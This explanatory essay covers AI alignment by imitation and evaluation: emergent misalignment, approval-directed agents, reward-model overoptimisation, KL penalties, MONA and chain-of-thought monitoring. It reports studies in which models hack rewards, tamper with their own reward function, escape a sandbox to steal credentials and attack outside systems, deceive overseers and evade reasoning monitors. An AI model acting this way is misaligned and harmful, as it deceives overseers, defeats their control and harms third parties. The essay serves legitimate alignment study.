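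A simplified calculation suggests why a few thousand examples can have such a broad effect. Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability that the writer it imitates is well-meaning and a 1% probability that the writer is malicious. A well-meaning writer inserts a hidden flaw 1% of the time and a malicious one 90% of the time. One flawed example raises the probability of malice to 48%, and a second raises it to 99%. If the user has asked for the flaw, both writers supply it equally often and the probability doesn't change. Cloning can make demonstrations with unrequested flaws more likely by making a malicious character more likely, though it doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly.

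*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. The effect appeared in up to 40% of answers, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Such data look harmful to a reader, but subliminal learning can pass on traits through outputs that look innocent.

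Another of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter rebut also involves a model slipping into a bad character. It comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator comes to believe that its own actions belong to the story of a superintelligent AI, so it continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this belief is unlikely to arise unless someone arranges it, and that a human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would succeed. Betley and colleagues' results don't refute that reply, since human authors also write boasts about enslaving humanity. But the results weaken the assumption that an imitator inherits the restraint of ordinary people, because its training text also contains villains, and a small set of demonstrations can determine which characters it copies.

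OpenAI researchers found direct signs of such a character in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the network linked to morally dubious characters, and strengthening or weakening it increased or reduced the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. They also produced the same misalignment without demonstrations, by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers.

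## What evaluation offers for alignment, and where it fails

Evaluation lets people rule out behaviour that no teacher would demonstrate. Suppose a model learns office work by copying an assistant's recorded actions, which never include deleting the company's only backup to free disk space. As in the earlier example with four actions, the records don't show how much worse the deletion is than other unrecorded actions. If a person sees the model propose the deletion, they can give it a very low score before any data is lost.

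People can also recognise their own mistakes. Code written by a tired programmer contains slips, and a model trained to copy it learns to reproduce them along with everything else. The same programmer, reading the code the next morning, would mark them as wrong.

In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano argues that copying people isn't a very good strategy even for tasks they can do. He is interested in training on people's judgements instead, partly because this makes it clear that the method assumes a person can tell which of two attempts is better.

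That assumption allows for work the judge couldn't do, such as the simulated backflip, but not for work the judge can't understand. Christiano gives the example of an infrastructure bill. More computation can find bills that score higher on any given measure, but a person would find it very hard to say which of two bills would be better for society. He considers it unclear how to exceed human ability to predict which legislation is good.

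### Approval-directed agents

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an agent that relies on a person's judgement at every step. It estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{overseer's rating of }a\big]$$

This differs from an imitator, which does what the person would do, and from an agent that maximises some measured outcome. Suppose the task is to find subscribers for a newsletter.

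| Action | Chance that the person would do it | Person's rating out of 10 | New subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the usual invitation | 98% | 6 | 100 |
| Send a clearer invitation than the person usually writes | 2% | 9 | 200 |
| Use an honest method that the person can't follow | 0% | 3 | 1,000 |
| Sign people up without asking them | 0% | 0 | 50,000 |

The copycat nearly always sends the usual invitation, and an agent that maximises subscribers signs people up without asking. The approval-directed agent sends the clearer invitation, but it also passes over the honest method that would have brought in 1,000 people, because an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer. Christiano accepts that the less capable of the two limits how good the agent's decisions can be.

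He suggests several ways to raise that limit. The overseer only has to rate actions hypothetically, so the agent can predict what the overseer would conclude after hours of thought, with powerful computers and many assistants. The overseer can also rate small decisions within a larger task, such as which chess moves to examine, so that the whole system plays better than the overseer could. An approval-directed agent can also help define a better overseer for its successor.

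Evaluation's main safety advantage is that errors should do less damage. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the agent will act half-heartedly, and people will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error so that its users don't correct it, whereas an approval-directed agent would hide an error only if the overseer approved of hiding it.

The ratings still need to reflect how bad each mistake is. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead deducts only 0.005 for an unnecessary wait, waiting has an expected rating of about 0.995, which is higher than the 0.99 for crossing, so the agent waits.

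It also matters whether the agent predicts what the overseer thinks of a plan now or what the overseer will say after the plan has succeeded. An agent that maximises the later verdict can gain by deceiving or manipulating the overseer first. If the agent instead judges plans by the overseer's present standards, a plan to deceive the overseer gets a low rating because the overseer would object to it.

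Christiano's most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. An agent might, for example, make it a goal to predict the overseer's ratings accurately. He suggested making the internal decisions approval-directed as well, so that the agent performs a calculation because the overseer would approve of doing so. Such an agent wouldn't search for actions that the overseer mistakenly rates highly.

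### An overseer who can't follow the idea

People consider several plans a second, so an AI doing many person-years of work would need billions of ratings, more than any person could supply directly. A learned model of the overseer would have to provide them, and the AI would act on that model's errors.

Even a perfect model of the overseer's judgment would be limited by the overseer's knowledge. An agent trying to invent a new material might propose a technique that no expert has described. The overseer couldn't tell whether the idea was promising because they wouldn't understand it. They could wait and judge the laboratory outcome instead, but then the agent could gain by making the result look better than it was. Giving the overseer more time and more assistants would help only if the assistants' explanations were reliable.

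Human pride suggests that approval can guide a capable mind without limiting it to the approver's ideas. Suppose a physicist would love to be praised by a scrupulously honest teacher she admires. She wouldn't want to win that praise by faking honesty, because she can imagine what the teacher would think of the trick. The teacher needn't understand her physics, or even be alive. The teacher's imagined approval governs how the physicist behaves, while her own curiosity and expertise supply the ideas.

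Something similar might work in an AI, but the analogy doesn't explain how to train it. If the imagined teacher's standards drift from what is good, nothing corrects them. Some people may behave well partly because their abilities are limited, and an AI might not share those limits.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

The main drawback of evaluation is *reward hacking*, where a learner scores highly in a way its designers didn't intend. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a learned reward. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and scored the answers with the large one.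 The large model's score, which stood for true quality, first rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For *best-of-n*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and for reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

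where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. If $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ in the first formula, quality peaks at $d=2.5$, when the learner chooses among about 1,400 answers. By $d=5$ the whole gain has disappeared, though getting there would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

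Random errors in the small reward model can't explain the fall. If its score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every apparent gain would be real, and true quality would keep rising with the score. Since quality fell, the reward model must have made other kinds of error on the answers it rated highest.

DPO and similar methods don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described how often GPT-4 preferred answers from models trained this way, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

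More preference data help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain when true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new question, and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ random draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above average. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further divergence from the starting policy can't raise the limit and may lead the policy to exploit errors in the reward model.

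To test the predicted effect of $M$, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, this 500-fold increase in data raises it by only about 40%. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gains, but one based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%. The experiments are therefore good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Like Gao and colleagues' work, they are also limited because a large reward model is more consistent than the people it replaces.

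### From cheating on tasks to attacking computers

A learner that cheats during training may also cheat elsewhere. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments, the tasks and automatic graders that developers use to train real models. They chose environments they knew a model could cheat, to approximate a real training run in which developers had made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

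The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour became worse outside those tasks. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its isolated computer, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. In one test, the model was told that it had access to the real internet but that targets outside the exercise were not allowed. It attacked an outside company's systems even after describing them as real. Elsewhere it tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. One simulation was based on an incident that OpenAI described in an August 2026 report, in which its agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

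Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations, so the training is a likely cause. However, the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of cheating from other effects of so much reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind recent real incidents.

The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score, but the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the current episode. By contrast, the models fine-tuned on insecure code expressed malice in answers to unrelated questions. The narrower misbehaviour is also harder to find, because ordinary alignment tests often have no obvious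 grader.

Qi and colleagues recommend searching training environments for ways to cheat, monitoring what models do during training, and using *inoculation prompting*. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it no longer implies bad intentions. The classroom request in the insecure-code experiment had a similar effect.

### Scoring within the range of imitation

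Developers can limit reward hacking by using a score only to choose among outputs that an imitator might produce. One simple method is best-of-n, which samples $n$ answers from the imitator and keeps the one with the highest score. If the imitator writes a particular harmful answer with probability $q$, the chance that it appears among the $n$ answers is at most $nq$. If $q$ is one in a million, the chance that best-of-100 returns the harmful answer is at most one in 10,000, however much the evaluator overrates it.

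A KL penalty offers a different kind of protection. Let $\pi_0$ be the imitator, or reference policy, and $r(y)$ the score of output $y$. Training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is the reference policy with each output reweighted by the exponential of its score:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

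To see why, solve the second formula for $r(y)$ and substitute it into the first. The result is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy affects only the last term, which is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Outputs with equal scores therefore keep their original proportions. In the prime-number example, the wrong answer would become rarer, but the relative likelihoods of the four correct answers would not change. An output that the reference policy never produces remains impossible, whatever its score.

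Suppose the only two outputs are an honest answer that scores 1 and a cheating answer that mistakenly scores 2. Training with the penalty multiplies the odds of cheating by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table gives the resulting chance of cheating.

| $\beta$ | If the reference policy cheats 10% of the time | If it cheats one time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
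| 0.05 | Almost 100% | 99.8% |

A strong penalty keeps rare cheating rare, but it also limits how much the policy can learn from correct scores. A weaker penalty can abruptly stop protecting against cheating. Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the chance of the very rare cheat from 2.2% to 99.8%, and doubling the difference in score at $\beta=0.1$ has the same effect. Unlike best-of-n, the penalty therefore sets no fixed limit on harm unless the developer can also limit how much the evaluator overrates bad outputs.

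Cohen and colleagues' objection, that an imitator gives dangerous actions some small probability, applies here too. The problem is worse because developers often limit the average divergence over all questions, which lets a policy stay close to the reference on most questions and depart completely on a few. If, on 1% of questions, the policy always takes an action that the reference would take one time in a million, the average rises by only about 0.2 bits.

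Choosing the divergence limit for the best average quality doesn't make that limit safe either. Aouad and colleagues recommend a limit that grows like $\ln(pM)$. With 300,000 comparisons, that is up to 12.6 nats, or about 18 bits, which is close to the roughly 20 bits that would let a policy take a one-in-a-million action every time.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve true quality at a given divergence. Its effect resembled stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings. The penalty measures how unusual a change is, which is only loosely related to how much harm it does. They pointed out that a very small but well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL limit.

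### Judging steps or outcomes

Developers also have to decide how much of an agent's behaviour to judge at once. In the interview with Filan, Christiano considers an AI that sends emails to a friend for him. He could rate each email on its own, rate it after seeing the friend's reply, or rate how much the AI had helped the friendship after three years. An AI that had sent a hundred billion emails might know far better than he does which one would get a good reply, so rating each email on its own could waste much of its skill. Waiting for results makes the judgement easier but gives the AI more room to manipulate the measures he relies on.

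Christiano gives an extreme example of this, in which an AI predicts videos of the future and people choose the one they like best. The AI could arrange for a pleasant village to stand in front of the camera while everything outside the picture goes badly. People would then have judged the video correctly without learning anything about the rest of the world.

*MONA* (2025) proposes a middle course, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to prepare a hack several steps in advance. MONA instead trains each action on

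$$r^I+r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards never flow back to earlier actions.

Suppose a programming agent first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Weak tests lead to an average final score of 10 because almost any code passes them, while thorough tests lead to an average of 6. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours weak tests. Under MONA, the overseer judges the tests when the agent writes them. It might give weak tests 2 points and thorough tests 8, so the agent learns to write thorough tests, even though its code will pass them less often.

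The overseer's approval supplies the foresight that the training rule leaves out. *MONA* acknowledges that the agent can still exploit an overseer's mistake about a single step, but such hacks should be easier to address than ones spread over many steps. Like an approval-directed agent, an agent trained this way won't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer can't see why the first step is useful.

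### Correcting a clone with feedback

Feedback can also correct demonstrations without asking the learner to maximise a reward. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, start with a few good demonstrations and a larger number of imperfect ones. An evaluator watches recordings of the imperfect demonstrations and marks particular actions as good or bad. Training then adds a penalty to the usual imitation loss:

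$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{imitation}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\ln\tau(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and $\tau$ converts the feedback into a weight for each action $a$ in situation $s$. An action marked bad once usually has a weight of 10, and unmarked actions have a weight of 1. If the policy takes the bad action 60% of the time in that situation, the penalty is $0.6\ln10$, or about 1.4, and it falls to zero as the policy stops taking that action. When an action is marked good, every other action gets the higher weight.

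In one task, an agent had to reach a goal through a narrow safe corridor. The good demonstrations followed the corridor, while the imperfect ones circled the goal without entering it. Poole and Lee measured misalignment as the share of steps on which the agent broke a rule, such as touching a hazard. With human feedback, misalignment under the strongest imitation method was up to 92% lower in this task and up to 67% lower on a harder route. The method also outperformed one that used the same feedback as a reward, which fits the earlier finding that people use praise and punishment to communicate what they want.

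The largest improvement, up to 98%, came in a simulated swimming task with a speed limit. A program generated the feedback for that task from the same speed violations that Poole and Lee used to measure misalignment. The result therefore shows what accurate feedback can achieve, but doesn't test how well people can provide it.

Most of the benefit came from negative feedback. Removing positive feedback from the good demonstrations hardly changed the results in the navigation tasks, which supports the idea that people can add useful information by rejecting actions. But the evaluator could mark only actions that appeared in the recordings, and the method worked less well when the imperfect demonstrations had little in common with the desired behaviour. In the navigation tasks, it was barely better than plain imitation when only 20% of the imperfect demonstrations had feedback.

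### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers and monitoring programs can read this reasoning for signs of cheating, as Qi and colleagues did.

The two training signals affect a model's written reasoning differently. Cloning readable demonstrations encourages the model to write readable reasoning, although it may copy the style of an explanation without relying on the content. A score for the final answer rewards whatever reasoning preceded a success, whether or not people can understand it. If developers also penalise reasoning that looks suspicious, the model can improve its score by hiding the evidence instead of changing its behaviour. *MONA* argues that its method removes one reason for opaque strategies, because an agent gets no approval or later reward for pursuing a plan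 that the overseer can't understand.

Evidence from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, makes readability a practical concern. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's chain of thought in its model card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. Those findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. It also reported that the model was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

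Training on scores does not explain the whole decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI says that preserving its ability to monitor chains of thought is a core goal of its research.
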